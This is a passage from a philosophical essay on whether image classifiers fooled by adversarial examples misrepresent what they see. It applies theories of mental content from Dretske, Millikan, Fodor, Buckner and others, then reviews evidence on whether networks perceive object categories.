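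Even a perfect correlation wouldn't settle whether the state represents "dog" or "dog pattern". If every picture that produced the state showed a dog and contained the pattern, the probability of each given the state would be 1. A stricter version of the theory requires the correlation to hold by law rather than by chance. This may favour the pattern, because a cat picture altered to contain it could have appeared in training and would have produced the state, at least until training corrected the response.

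In the deterministic experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, the network learned to label many natural frogs correctly, although the only training images labeled "frog" were altered dogs. On the learning-period theory, its "frog" state cannot mean "frog". It could mean "frog pattern" or "altered dog". If it means "altered dog", the network makes a mistake whenever it labels a real frog "frog".

Dretske later relaxed the requirement of perfect correlation and relied more on function. On this account, learning gives an internal state control over behaviour because the state indicates something that matters to the animal, and the state thereby acquires the function of indicating that thing. But a bird's feeding signal may correlate to different degrees with houseflies, flies, prey and small dark specks, and reinforcement depends only on how well each of these correlates with reward. Buckner concludes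 that Dretske's theory either fixes content but gives an unrealistic account of error, or allows realistic errors but leaves content unsettled. Unsettled content also undermines the notion of error because, as Dretske remarks in a passage that Buckner quotes, one can then excuse any mistake by changing what the system is supposed to indicate.

Dretske discussed this problem using a case that resembles an adversarial attack. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into mud with little oxygen, where they thrive. Someone who holds a bar magnet above them can lead them up to their deaths, much as an attacker can fool a classifier by adding the dog pattern to an image of a cat. Whether the bacteria have made an error depends on the function of their magnets. They have if the function is to indicate low oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the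 direction of the local magnetic field, which the magnets indicated correctly.

Dretske required that a creature be able to learn any number of new ways to detect the same distant thing, so that no fixed list of nearby signals could be what its state represents. A classifier meets something like this requirement while its engineers keep training it on new kinds of photographs. Once they freeze it, a fixed set of pixel arrangements produces the dog state. The set is enormous, but the state could still represent that one of these arrangements is present rather than that a dog is. Philosophers disagree about whether the requirement solves the problem even for animals, and Dretske seems to have dropped it as a general condition on content.

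### Training as the process of selection

Dretske's later account belongs to teleosemantics, a family of theories that derive a state's content from biological functions. On the usual view, a trait's function is whatever earlier instances of the trait did that led natural selection to preserve it. A heart has the function of pumping blood even when it fails to pump. Similarly, a state can have the function of corresponding to dogs even when a cat causes it.

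A classifier has no evolutionary history, so training would have to take the place of natural selection. Some teleosemantic theories already allow learning to create functions. But gradient descent is an unusual form of selection, because it adjusts a single set of parameters, strengthening whatever lowers the loss, with no population of networks that compete and reproduce. The philosopher Justin Garson argues that selection requires only that some things persist at the expense of others, not that they reproduce. Training plausibly fits that looser notion, but teleosemantic theories alone do not settle whether it does.

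If training counts as selection, the next question is what it selects for. A common choice of loss for a picture x with the label y is

L = −log p_y(x),

where p_y(x) is the probability that the network gives to the label. Only the picture and the label enter this formula. If the descriptions "shows a dog" and "contains the dog pattern" apply to exactly the same training pictures, the loss is the same whichever description we have in mind. So are the gradients and the final network, and nothing in the training favours one content over the other.

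In practice, some pictures fit only one of the two descriptions. Suppose a training set has 500 dogs and 500 cats, and the dog pattern occurs in 480 of the dog pictures and 20 of the cat pictures. A network that used only the pattern would be right 96% of the time. On the other 40 pictures, the loss would push it towards features that predict the label better, and never towards following the pattern against the label. Training therefore favours the pattern only as a means of matching the labels, which is a reason to say that the state's function is to indicate what the labels track. Robust training adds altered cat pictures labelled "cat", which would strengthen this reason.

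Some of the labels may be wrong. If someone has labelled a wolf "dog", the loss rewards the network for answering "dog". Training therefore selects for agreement with the labels, so the "dog" output could represent "picture that people label 'dog'" rather than "dog". The classifier is wrong about the altered cat on either reading, because people would still label it "cat".

Karen Neander's version of teleosemantics gives a more modest content. She argues that a sensory state represents what the system has the function of responding to, and that a system can have the function of responding only to things it is causally sensitive to. The frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and motion but not to nutritional value, so its signal means "small, dark, moving thing". By the same reasoning, the classifier responds to ears, fur and fine patterns, but not to an animal's species except through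 how the animal looks in photographs. Its state would mean something like "thing with this dog-like combination of features".

The attacker added the dog pattern to the picture file but did not change the cat. The classifier's state is therefore inaccurate if it represents something about the animal's coat, and accurate if it represents only the pixels. Neander also holds that when a system responds to something nearby as a means of responding to something further away, it represents the more distant thing. This favours the coat over the pixels, provided that the pattern in ordinary photographs comes from the animals and not from the cameras that people use to photograph dogs.

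Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, a perfect copy of himself created by a chance collision of particles. On standard teleosemantic theories that rely on history, Swampman's states have no content because he has no history of selection. The states of a classifier whose parameters were random numbers that happened to match those of a trained one would likewise have no content, even though it would give the same output for every picture. Many philosophers find this conclusion hard to accept for Swampman. It is perhaps easier to accept for a classifier, but it means that nobody could tell what a network represents by inspecting its parameters alone.

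### The consumer of the signal

In Ruth Millikan's theory, a representation's content depends mainly on what uses it. A producer sends a signal and a consumer acts on it, and selection or learning has shaped them to work together. The content is the condition that the signal must match for the consumer to succeed in the way that explains its past successes. In the frog, the consumer is the mechanism that moves the tongue. Its function is to feed the frog, which it did in the past when the signal coincided with food. The signal therefore means "frog food" and is false when a pellet triggers it.

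Millikan's theory covers signals between animals as well as brain states, but applying it to a classifier requires deciding what the consumer is, meaning the system that uses the classifier's state. For example, the consumer might be a pet door that unlocks when a camera's classifier enters its dog state. If engineering can supply functions as learning does, the door has the function of letting dogs in, and it has succeeded when the state coincided with a dog outside. The state then means "dog at the door", and it is false when an altered picture causes the door to let in a cat.

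A different consumer could reverse the verdict. For example, a program might use the same state to choose settings for compressing pictures with the dog pattern. The settings would work equally well on the altered cat picture. Since the program's success depends only on the pattern, the state would mean "dog pattern" and be accurate, even if the two classifiers had identical parameters.

Consumers can also give a state a content very different from anything the network detects. Suppose that a henhouse door closes whenever the dog state occurs, and that this has protected the hens because dogs threaten them. On Millikan's theory, the state would mean "threat to hens". It would then be in error when an altered picture of a harmless cat triggers it, but not when an altered picture of a fox does.

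Paul Pietroski objects to results like this with a story about imaginary creatures called kimu. A mutation gives them a state that occurs in response to red, which they enjoy, and every morning it leads them up a hill to look for something red. The climb happens to keep them away from predators in the valley. Millikan's theory implies that the state means "no predators here", although a kimu might not recognise a predator if it saw one. Millikan accepts this and replies that a state can represent properties that do not cause it, as a tortoise's state might represent food although nutritional value is invisible. If her reply works, a classifier's state could mean "threat to hens". If it doesn't, what the network can detect must also limit the state's content, as Neander's theory requires.

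Many classifiers don't control a door or any other device. The network's output layer could count as the consumer, because training adjusts it together with the earlier layers, but it succeeds when the label is right, which brings back the question of what the labels track. A person who searches a photo collection for images the classifier labeled "dog" is a clearer consumer. The label is then a signal to that person, much as a beaver's tail splash is a signal to other beavers, but this doesn't show that states inside the network have the same content. On Millikan's theory, a state that nothing uses has no content.

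In David Papineau's theory, a desire's content is the result that selection or learning gave it the function of bringing about. A belief's truth condition is the condition that guarantees that actions based on the belief satisfy the desires behind them. If someone who wants food goes to the fridge, the belief behind the action is that there is food in the fridge. A classifier has no desires, so this version assigns it no content unless its users' desires are used instead. Papineau's more recent version also covers simpler systems. In that version, content is the condition that ensures that the consumer's behaviour achieves its specific function. For the pet door, that condition is again a dog outside.

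### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor wanted to fix content without relying on a history of selection. Rubner (2023), in *Theories of perceptual content and cases of reliable spatial misperception*, restates his theory for perception as two conditions. A state R represents things as being F if:

1. There is a lawlike connection between being F and causing R.
2. If there are lawlike connections between other properties and causing R, they depend on the connection in condition 1, and it does not depend on them.

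A horse on a dark night may make someone think "cow", but only because cows cause that thought and the horse looks like a cow. If cows stopped causing the thought, horses would stop too, but cows would still cause it if horses didn't. The thought therefore means "cow" and not "cow or horse on a dark night".

Fodor did not apply this test to adversarial examples, but it clearly answers part of the question. After ordinary training, dogs can produce the dog state through visible features, such as ears and tails, as well as through the dog pattern. Altered cats produce it mainly through the pattern. If the network ignored the pattern, altered cats would stop producing the state, but many dogs would still produce it. Dogs would stop producing it only if the network ignored both the visible features and the pattern, and then altered cats would stop too. The state's connection with altered cats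 thus depends on its connection with dogs, but not the other way round. By this test, the state represents "dog" rather than "dog or altered cat", and classifying an altered cat as a dog is an error.

The case for "dog" over "dog pattern" as the state's content is less clear, because changing the dogs can also break their connection to the state. If dogs had evolved different ears and coats, they might no longer produce the state, but the pattern still would. The choice between the two contents depends on which way of breaking the connection counts, and the two conditions do not specify this.

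Attacks that exploit bugs, like Nakkiran's, also pose a problem for Fodor's theory. If the network were changed to ignore everything that dogs share, the bug might remain. Altered cats would then produce the state independently of dogs, which violates the second condition, so the theory would not assign the state the content "dog". This result is odd because a response to a bug looks even more like a mistake than a response to the dog pattern does. Fodor might deny that a bug involves a lawlike connection, but in a network with fixed weights the connection is perfectly regular.

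### States that are wrong whenever they occur

On all these theories, a state is accurate at least some of the time. But Rubner argues that some states in human vision are always inaccurate under normal conditions. In an experiment by Nundy and colleagues, people rotated a line until it seemed to continue one arm of an angle. Their settings showed that they saw acute angles as slightly too large, so that a 30° angle looked like about 33°. A 33° angle looks like about 36°. The state that represents 33° therefore normally occurs in response to 30° angles, not 33° angles.

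This is a difficulty for Fodor, whose first condition requires angles of 33° to cause the state. Informational theories would have to give the state a function that it never fulfils, and a consumer that needed an angle of exactly 33° would always fail. Rubner's solution lets a state represent one value if it reliably occurs with a nearby one. How near is an empirical matter, about 3° for angles, and the discrepancy must also have an explanation. Here the explanation is that the visual system has to estimate a three-dimensional scene from a flat retinal image, and it relies on regularities in natural scenes that usually help but sometimes mislead it.

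The altered cat is a different kind of error, because under normal conditions the dog state mostly occurs when there is a dog. Only a tenth of CIFAR-10 test pictures show dogs, but roughly 95% of the pictures that produce the dog state in a network with 95% accuracy show dogs. Much weaker correlations can be enough for a state to represent something. In an example from Peter Godfrey-Smith that Rubner discusses, the chance that a predator is present is 20% in general and 35% when an animal's alarm state occurs. Most of the alarms are false, but the state can represent predators because missing one would be so dangerous. A theory that fails for angles might therefore still give the right answer about the altered cat.

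The angle example is more relevant to the premise that the features a state responds to determine its content. If those features alone determined content, the state that responds to a 30° angle would represent 30°, and people would not misperceive the angle. The example assumes that the line-matching task shows how the angle looks to people, which is plausible but open to dispute.

Rubner doesn't discuss classifiers, and his solution doesn't extend to them easily because it relies on distances between magnitudes. There is no obvious scale on which a cat is within a small margin of being a dog.

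### The ability to correct one's own errors

Buckner proposes that a representation's content depends on how learning will revise it, rather than on its past. Some systems predict their next inputs, compare them with what arrives, and revise their representations when a prediction fails. His main example is a network model of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in learning. Its middle layer has fewer units than its input, so the network can't memorise every regularity. It learns to separate situations that predict different outcomes and to merge those that predict the same one. Revisions that worsen predictions tend not to last. Over time, a representation settles on a stable cluster of properties, which for an animal is often a natural kind such as ducks.

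On Buckner's theory, a representation's content is the property it would indicate better if learning from mistakes revised it. Suppose that a plastic decoy fools an animal. The animal expects quacking and feathers, and when these don't appear, it has evidence of a mistake without being told that the object is a decoy. If such evidence would lead it to distinguish ducks from decoys, its representation already meant "duck" when the decoy fooled it. Buckner applies the same reasoning to his three-year-old daughter, who called a tiger a "big kitty" at the zoo. He argues that she was still representing cats, because her mistakes would lead her to tell cats from tigers.

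A frog that never learns to ignore pellets has no forward-looking content, although its signal may have a simpler kind of content that comes from evolution. Extending Buckner's view to the frozen classifier implies that it lacks forward-looking content too, since it would answer "dog" every time it was shown the same altered cat. Engineers could retrain it, but Buckner sets aside learning from labels because the programmer who supplies the right answers is doing what a theory of content is supposed to explain. That reason implies that the classifier lacks forward-looking content even during training.

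Buckner's learning requirement may seem too strict, because a person whose brain injury prevents new learning can still mistake a cat for a dog. Buckner could answer that his definition refers to properly functioning learning, and that the injured person has the right kind of mechanism, though it is damaged. A frozen classifier has no such mechanism.

A robot that keeps learning might have a state that means "dog" even when an altered picture fools it, because the robot can find evidence of its own mistakes. For example, the state might lead it to predict barking, and then the animal meows. Learning without labels is not enough, though. A network that only fills in hidden parts of pictures can discover mistakes about pixels, but correcting them might make its states track whatever helps with that task rather than dogs.

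Buckner's theory also suggests experiments. In a study by Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner, ravens learned to watch through a peephole as an experimenter hid food, which they then stole. Later, when the ravens hid their own food near an open peephole and heard another raven, they guarded it as if they were being watched, although they saw no other bird. They had connected a new cue with being seen, which is evidence that they represented seeing and not just the direction of another bird's gaze. A comparable test for a network would check whether its dog state can come to respond to new signs of dogs, such as barking, without anyone labelling them, and a frozen classifier would fail it.

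### Content from the history of the labels

Perhaps the content comes from the labels. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, discuss an imaginary program, SmartCredit, which gives a loan applicant called Lucie a credit score of 550. Lucie asks why the number is about her creditworthiness. A diagram of the network's connections doesn't help her. It is more informative to learn that the programmers trained SmartCredit on millions of old cases that human assessors had scored. With other training data, the same program might have learned to identify people's political affiliations or favourite films.

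Cappelen and Dever defend externalism about AI, the view that facts outside a system help determine what its states and outputs mean. They think existing externalist theories are modelled too closely on human beings and need to become more general. For SmartCredit, they start from the claim that its outputs are about credit risk because of their causal history.

On that starting point alone, without the full theory's further conditions, the network misrepresents the altered cat as a dog. Its dog state owes its role to photographs that people labelled "dog", and those people used the word to refer to dogs, so the state means "dog". A critic might object that the photographs also showed mammals, pets and the dog pattern, so the state could mean any of these instead. The externalist can reply that the labellers meant none of these by "dog", and that the network inherits the meaning of their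 word.

The reply settles the content more firmly than the loss could, but it relies on a meaning that people already had in mind. This is a drawback for explaining how content arises, which is why Buckner excludes supervised learning, but it is less of a drawback for finding out what a particular classifier represents. A bank's customers, for example, can ask what a score means without a theory of how words acquire their meanings.

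### Whether mathematical contents are enough

Frances Egan's view avoids the choice between "dog" and "dog pattern". She argues that explanations in cognitive science need only mathematical contents, the inputs and outputs of the function that a system computes, together with facts about the system's environment. She treats the claim that cells in the eye represent edges as a convenient gloss on a calculation. On this view, a classifier represents lists of numbers and probabilities, and "dog" is our gloss. The network calculates the probabilities for the altered picture correctly, so in mathematical terms it has made no error.

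In *Troubles with mathematical contents*, Facchin uses adversarial examples to argue that Egan's account leaves something unexplained. When a person's hand overshoots a cup, Egan can say that the motor system miscalculated a distance, and larger miscalculations go with larger overshoots. Facchin finds no such correlation for adversarial examples, because networks with different parameters, and hence different mathematical contents, often make the same mistake on the same picture. He adds that nobody predicted adversarial examples from knowing what function these networks compute, and that attempts to explain them refer to objects and to human judgements of similarity.

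The argument is only partly convincing. Researchers may know a function without having worked out all its consequences, so their surprise doesn't show that the mathematics is insufficient. Attackers use the network's gradients to find the perturbations. Networks with different parameters can also respond alike to a shared non-robust feature, which has a purely mathematical definition. That similarity can explain why an attack on one network also works on another, and the explanation doesn't need to mention dogs. But the mathematics can't explain why the shared response counts as a failure. That explanation requires the fact that the picture shows a cat, though Egan could say that this fact belongs to the gloss.

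Facchin also objects that mathematical contents are themselves indeterminate. A device might have two inputs that each take the value @ or #, and output @ when both inputs are @ and # otherwise. It computes "and" if @ stands for "true" and "or" if @ stands for "false", though it works the same way in both cases. Replacing contents about dogs with mathematical ones therefore leaves the problem of choosing between contents that fit the system equally well.

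### How the verdicts differ

None of these theories requires the features a state responds to be visible to people. If the state does not mean "dog" under one of them, the reason is that the training pictures do not separate dogs from their appearance, that nothing uses the state in the right way, or that the network cannot correct itself. The same reasons could apply to a network that responded only to ears and tails. The verdicts below are for an attack that adds the dog pattern.

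| Theory | Content assigned | Is the altered cat misrepresented? | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple causal theory | Dog or altered cat | No | Nothing, since any cause joins the content |
| Dretske's learning period | Dog or dog pattern, undecided | Only if the content is "dog" | Training pictures that separate dogs from the pattern |
| Training as selection | Probably what the labels track | Probably | Labels that track something else |
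| Neander | A dog-like combination of features | Yes, if the features belong to the animal and not the picture | A pattern that comes from cameras |
| Millikan and Papineau | The condition that the consumer needs | Yes for the pet door, no for the compression program | A different consumer, or none |
| Fodor | Dog, not "dog or altered cat"; the dog pattern is not excluded | Only if the content is "dog" | A network that uses only the pattern |
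| Rubner's amended theories | No clear content for categories | No clear verdict | A measure of closeness between categories |
| Forward-looking theory | No forward-looking content | No | The ability to detect and correct its own errors |
| Causal history of the labels | Dog | Yes | Labellers who meant something else |
| Egan's mathematical contents | Pixel values and probabilities | No | A miscalculation |

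## Whether the classifier perceives the object category

A state can represent a dog without being a perception of one. If a neighbour tells you there is a dog behind the fence, you form a belief about a dog you have not seen. So even if some theory of content correctly assigns the content "dog" to the classifier's state, the classifier may not perceive dogs. It might perceive only textures or shapes, or it might perceive nothing and merely respond to arrangements of pixels.

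### What perception requires beyond content

The philosopher Tyler Burge distinguishes perceiving from merely sensing. Burge and Burge, in *Shape, Perspective, and What Is and Is Not Perceived*, illustrate the difference with a round dinner plate. A tilted plate casts an elliptical image on the retina. The visual system senses the ellipse, in that the ellipse affects later processing, but we perceive a round plate at an angle. This capacity is a perceptual constancy: it represents a property of the environment stably even when the retinal images vary greatly. Burge and Burge treat such constancies as the mark of perception. They also hold that perception can be unconscious, so we don't have to decide whether a network is conscious to ask whether it perceives.

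Perceptual constancy requires separating an object's properties from how the object happens to affect the eye. Someone who sees a tilted plate does this by representing both its shape and its tilt. Giving the same answer every time is not enough, since a program that labelled every picture "dog" would do that too. A classifier that answers "dog" when shown a dog from any angle might have made this separation, or it might have learned a long list of views.

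Burge relies on constancies because a sense can be useful without being accurate. Springle (2019), in *Perception, Representation, Realism and Function*, illustrates this with Kathleen Akins's work on the sense of temperature, which seems to track how heat and cold affect the body more than how warm things are. Burge thinks scientists can explain such a sense without mentioning accuracy but cannot explain constancies this way, and Springle is not convinced. People asked how large a distant object looks often underestimate its size, and their answers change with the wording of the question. If vision has the function of representing sizes accurately, it regularly fails. Whoever is right about function, it would be unreasonable to require perfect constancy from a network when people don't have it.

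A second requirement concerns objects. *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks* (Peters and Kriegeskorte, 2021) describes how human vision divides a scene into things. It first groups edges and patches that probably belong together. It then fills in hidden parts. In experiments, a partly covered shape affects people's later responses as the complete shape would, not as its visible fragments would. Finally, it keeps records of a few selected objects. These records, called object files, last while the objects are out of sight. If something passes behind a screen and comes out with a different colour, or even as a different kind of thing, people may still see it as the same object.

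According to Peters and Kriegeskorte, feedforward convolutional networks, which pass each picture through their layers once, have no concept of an object and treat things as "stuff", the way one might summarise the texture of a lawn. In the example of the altered cat photograph, the perturbation usually covers the whole picture, including the background, and the output "dog" applies to the whole picture. The task doesn't require the network to pick out the animal and classify it as a dog. Peters and Kriegeskorte add that researchers have begun to build networks with lasting internal records of objects, so the limitation applies to plain classifiers, not to every possible network.

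Philosophers also dispute whether people perceive categories such as "dog", or perceive only a shape and a colour and then judge that the thing is a dog. Burge and Burge count categorising as part of perception. If they are wrong, the comparison with networks should be about the shapes and surfaces on which people base the judgement.

### The case that the network detects a proxy

A shortcut is a rule that classifies the available pictures correctly for reasons largely unrelated to the objects in them. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues describe an example in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*. Experimenters added a single pixel to each photograph, chosen to match the photograph's category. Networks trained on these photographs learned to classify them by the pixel rather than the object, even when people could barely see the pixel. A network state that tracks such a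 pixel is not a perception of the object, because the pixel was never part of the scene.

Texture is a less clear case. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another. People who see a cat's outline filled with elephant skin call it a cat. A standard network of the time classified it as an elephant with 63.9% confidence, and "cat" was not among its top three labels. Bowers and colleagues take this texture bias as evidence that networks and people recognise objects in different ways.

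Texture bias alone doesn't show that the network fails to perceive elephants. Unlike the inserted pixel, an elephant's skin is part of the elephant, and people can see it. A picture that combines a cat's shape with an elephant's skin has no correct label, since it shows neither a real cat nor a real elephant. Texture bias therefore supports the proxy view only if we also assume that shape is what makes something look like a member of its category.

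Other experiments examine how networks use shape when they do use it. Nicholas Baker and colleagues gave networks silhouettes, which contain no texture, and the networks recognised some of them. The networks did much worse when the outlines were made jagged, which spoils the small details of a shape but keeps the overall form. Rearranging the parts, which keeps many details but spoils the overall form, hurt them less. People have more trouble with rearranged parts than with jagged outlines. Networks also ignored relations between parts. After learning a figure made of a few lines, people rarely accepted a version in which one line had moved from above its neighbour to below it, but networks accepted it as the same figure even after training on such relations.

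Better training does not always make a network use the right features. Gaurav Malhotra and colleagues first trained a network to prefer shape. They then froze 49 of its 50 layers and trained the last layer on new figures that could be classified either by shape or by another feature, such as the colour of one segment. The network still relied on the other feature. Since the frozen layers could not change, they must already have carried the information about that feature that the last layer used. A preference for shape in a network's answers therefore doesn't show that its internal states respond only to shape.

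### Replies to Bowers and colleagues

Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, reply that such findings describe networks at one point in time. They say that some newer networks classify by shape much as people do, citing work on a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, and that some match or beat people on many kinds of distorted picture. The 2019 texture result therefore no longer holds as a claim about all networks. They accept that adversarial vulnerability and the reliance on local features remained. They also find it unsurprising that networks trained to label still photographs fail at other visual tasks. This is a fair point about performance and competence, but it doesn't apply to Malhotra's frozen network, which had learned to use shape and then did not use it.

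Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis*, reply more generally that neural networks can in principle carry out any computation, so the failure of particular networks cannot refute the whole class. They add that each failure has led to improvements. The discovery of texture bias, for example, led to training methods that make networks rely more on large-scale structure. Bowers et al. answer that they never proposed to abandon neural networks. The two sides are closer on perception than they sound, because a given classifier may fail to perceive the object category even if a future network could perceive it.

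They disagree more seriously about what counts as evidence of similarity. One popular method compares which pairs of pictures produce similar activity in a network and in a monkey's visual cortex. Bowers and colleagues report that networks trained to classify photographs by added patches of pixels could score as well on this measure as networks trained on ordinary photographs, if the experimenters placed the patches suitably. Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) states the principle behind this objection, that data support a claim only if the method could have revealed that the claim was false. A high score on this measure therefore cannot show that a network perceives dogs, because a patch detector can also score well. Golan and colleagues reply that controlled experiments may miss what it takes to see in realistic conditions, and that a good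 model should pass both kinds of test.

Progress since the first experiments is also uneven. Error consistency compares which pictures a person and a network get wrong. It is 0 if they agree only as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they always agree. If each is right on 90% of the pictures and their errors are unrelated, they will still both be right or both be wrong on 82%. Bowers and colleagues give a value of 0.17 for leading networks on pictures reduced to edges, which in this example would raise the agreement only to about 85%. Networks trained on much larger collections have come closer to people, but *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023) argues that, overall, networks rely more on strategies unlike ours as they become larger and more accurate. Both findings can be true, since a network may rely more on shape in one test while becoming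 less like us in other ways. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) concludes that networks are promising but not yet adequate models of how people recognise objects.

### Closed and broken squares

In *Can Machines Really See Objects in Images?*, Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to build a task without shortcuts. Each picture is a field of random black and white pixels with a square outline in the middle, one pixel wide and all one colour. In half the pictures the outline is complete, and in the rest one of its pixels has the wrong colour. The networks had to classify each outline as complete or incomplete.

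They did this almost perfectly in small pictures. As the pictures got larger, accuracy became unstable and then fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. The table gives the width in pixels at and above which even the best of five training runs stayed below 70% accuracy.

| Network | 5,000 training pictures per class | 40,000 training pictures per class |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 53 | 181 |
| ResNet50 | 61 | 209 |
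| ViT-Tiny | 37 | 89 |
| ViT-Base | 44 | 68 |

The vision transformers (ViTs) failed earlier than the convolutional ResNets, even though self-attention should help them with whole outlines. The ResNets could tell a closed square from pure noise at every size with at least 99.9% accuracy, so an inability to detect the squares does not explain their failures. They also continued to label their training pictures correctly well after they had begun to fail on new ones. Peng and colleagues conclude that the networks had memorised examples without learning what a closed square is.

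Their explanation is less convincing than the result. They define the "syntactic distance" between two pictures by comparing the instructions for turning the first into the second with those for turning it back. Flipping a pixel twice restores it, so the instructions for closing and breaking a square are the same and the distance is zero. They argue that no local cue can then separate the two classes reliably. But a list of flips can turn any black-and-white picture into any other, and the same list turns it back, so pure noise and a closed square are also at distance zero, although the networks separated them easily.

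A simple rule would solve the task, because the square is always in the same place. In a picture 100 pixels wide, the square's outline has 196 pixels, and a program could count the white ones. A closed square gives 0 or 196, and a broken one gives 1 or 195. The networks did not learn this rule, so they failed to detect a property of a whole outline. This is weaker evidence that machines do not see what people see, because Peng and colleagues report no test of people. Many people would probably miss a one-pixel gap in a field of noise unless they traced the outline.

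### The argument from regress

Another argument against networks requires no experiment. Buckner has compared convolutional networks with an old empiricist account of general ideas. On that account, we form the idea of a triangle by noticing what several triangles have in common and leaving out their differences. A network's pooling layers leave out some of the differences by merging the responses to similar patterns in different places.

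Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, argued against the empiricist account on the grounds that everything resembles other things in many respects. A red triangle resembles a red square in one respect and a green triangle in another. To group it with the square, one must already have singled out colour. If colour can be singled out only by its resemblance to earlier resemblances, the same question arises about those, and so on without end. Fodor made a related charge of circularity, that the notion of similar contents presupposes that of identical contents. If these objections carry over to networks, a classifier has only a bundle of dog-like pictures, not the category "dog".

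The regress would be a problem for a network that had to identify the respect in which pictures are similar before it could group them. A trained network doesn't have to do this, because its parameters, which the labels helped to set, already determine which differences change a unit's response. A unit that adds up the red in a picture and subtracts the green groups the red triangle with the red square, whether or not anything in the network has a concept of red.

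A defender of the regress argument can correctly reply that this gives the network only a boundary between arrangements of pixels, which is not yet a category of animals. But this is the disjunction problem again, not a separate regress. The argument also concerns concepts that can be used in logical reasoning, and perceiving a dog may not require such concepts. Finally, the argument would apply equally to a network that used only ears and tails, so it gives no reason to think that non-robust features in particular prevent perception.

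### Perceiving the category through other cues

People usually have three kinds of colour receptor. Most birds have a fourth, which responds to violet or ultraviolet light. Male and female blue tits look much alike to us, but their crowns reflect ultraviolet differently. We naturally say that blue tits see a difference between birds that we cannot see, not that they fail to perceive one another and detect only an ultraviolet proxy. Perhaps a classifier likewise perceives dogs through a pattern that we cannot see.

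Burge and Burge's distinction between what a percept represents and how it represents it helps to state this view. Percepts of a plate from two angles represent the same round shape in different ways. Burge and Burge also hold that features of the retinal image shape a percept without themselves being perceived. By analogy, a non-robust pattern could help a network perceive a dog even if the network does not perceive the pattern. This extends their distinction, which concerns viewpoints rather than unusual cues, but people too can recognise the same dog by its outline in fog and by its coat in a close-up.

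Different cues therefore don't always mean that different things are perceived. They do if the state follows the cue rather than the object when only one of them is present. The altered cat seems to be such a case, but a single error is weak evidence, since a person at a distance can also mistake a good stuffed dog for a real one.

The ultraviolet colour on a bird's crown stays with the bird as it turns and flies from sun into shade, and a visual system with colour constancy can adjust for the change of light. The non-robust pattern is comparable to this colour only if it comes from the dogs rather than from lenses or backgrounds, and if the network can recover it in different conditions. There is so far no direct evidence of either.

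### Mixed, graded or indeterminate content

Ordinary classifiers use robust and non-robust features together, and the two kinds may be entangled, so the case for saying that a classifier perceives the object category and the case against may each fit only partly. Suppose a network adds up evidence for "dog" and outputs "dog" if the total is above zero. The visible features of a dog add 2 and those of a cat subtract 2, while the fine pattern found in photographs of dogs adds 3 and the one found in photographs of cats subtracts 3.

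| Picture | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dog | 2 + 3 = 5 | Dog |
| Dog without any fine pattern | 2 | Dog |
| Dog's fine pattern on a picture of neither animal | 3 | Dog |
| Cat with a dog's fine pattern | −2 + 3 = 1 | Dog |
| Dog with a cat's fine pattern | 2 − 3 = −1 | Cat |

The dog state could have mixed content, such as "dog-shaped or dog-patterned", which would make it accurate about the altered cat. Its content could be graded, so that the state is more accurate about an ordinary dog than about the altered cat. Or its content could be indeterminate, with no fact about whether the altered cat makes the state inaccurate. These options differ only where the two kinds of feature indicate different categories, which seldom happens in ordinary photographs.

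A perceptual state can draw on several cues and still have a single content. People judge the shape of a tilted plate from shading, highlights, visible edges and the difference between the two eyes' images, yet they see one shape rather than a list of alternatives. The cues have a single content because the visual system treats them all as signs of the same property, and can discount one that conflicts with the others. The network in the example only adds its cues together. If real classifiers do no more than that, mixed or indeterminate content is the more cautious description.

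### Tests that could separate the three cases

The three cases imply different internal states in a network. Experimenters should therefore record its activations as well as its label, because the label can stay the same while the internal state changes considerably.

| Test | The network detects a proxy | It perceives the category through unusual cues | Its content is mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the fine pattern | The state disappears | The state survives if other cues remain | The state weakens |
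| Set the pattern against the visible animal | The state follows the pattern | The state follows whatever the other evidence supports | The state falls in between |
| Change viewpoint, lighting and camera | The state changes with the pixels | The state stays with the animal | Part of the state stays |

Researchers have run approximate versions of the first test using silhouettes, which remove texture, and robustified pictures, which remove most of the non-robust information. Springer and colleagues found that an ordinary network still correctly classified most pictures rebuilt from a slightly robust network's features. This counts against the simplest proxy view, on which the visible features have no effect on the network's output. But as the example shows, a network can pass this test and still follow the pattern whenever it conflicts with the visible features.

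Every successful attack that uses a useful non-robust feature is a version of the second test, and in each the pattern overrides the visible features. These attacks are not a fair test, however, because the attacker searches for an alteration that will have this effect and may make the pattern stronger than it is in any real photograph of a dog. A fairer experiment would add the pattern gradually, up to its usual strength in photographs of dogs, and record when the state changes. In the example above, it would change at two thirds of the usual strength. The deterministic experiment of Ilyas and colleagues does not provide this measurement, because the two kinds of feature conflicted only in the images used to train new networks.

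The second test could also check for grouping. If a change confined to the background turns the state for a cat into the state for a dog, the network has not assigned the pattern to the animal. Zhou and Firestone's photographs with an altered patch come close to this test, but people could see the patches.

The third test bears most directly on constancy, and it is the least complete. Bowers and colleagues cite experiments in which networks did much worse than people on objects in unfamiliar poses, but these experiments measured classification and did not separate robust from non-robust features. A fuller version would use photographs of the same dogs and cats taken from many angles, in several kinds of light and with different cameras, and check whether the state still corresponds to the animal in combinations new to the network. It should also check whether the network's activations encode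 the angle and the lighting separately, since a state that is merely unaffected by them would not show constancy in Burge's sense.

Changing the viewpoint alters many things at once, so the results of such experiments are easy to misread. In one study, people were slower to tell an ellipse from a tilted circle than from a circle seen head-on, and the experimenters concluded that people also perceive the tilted circle's elliptical outline. Burge and Burge object that tilting the circle also changed its shading and visible edge. The same problem would arise with photographs of a dog, because a new angle changes both its outline and the fine pattern of its fur. Experimenters would have to measure the pattern in each photograph and compare photographs in which only the outline or only the pattern has changed. No published experiment seems to have done this for non-robust features.

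## How robust training works and how it brings networks closer to human vision

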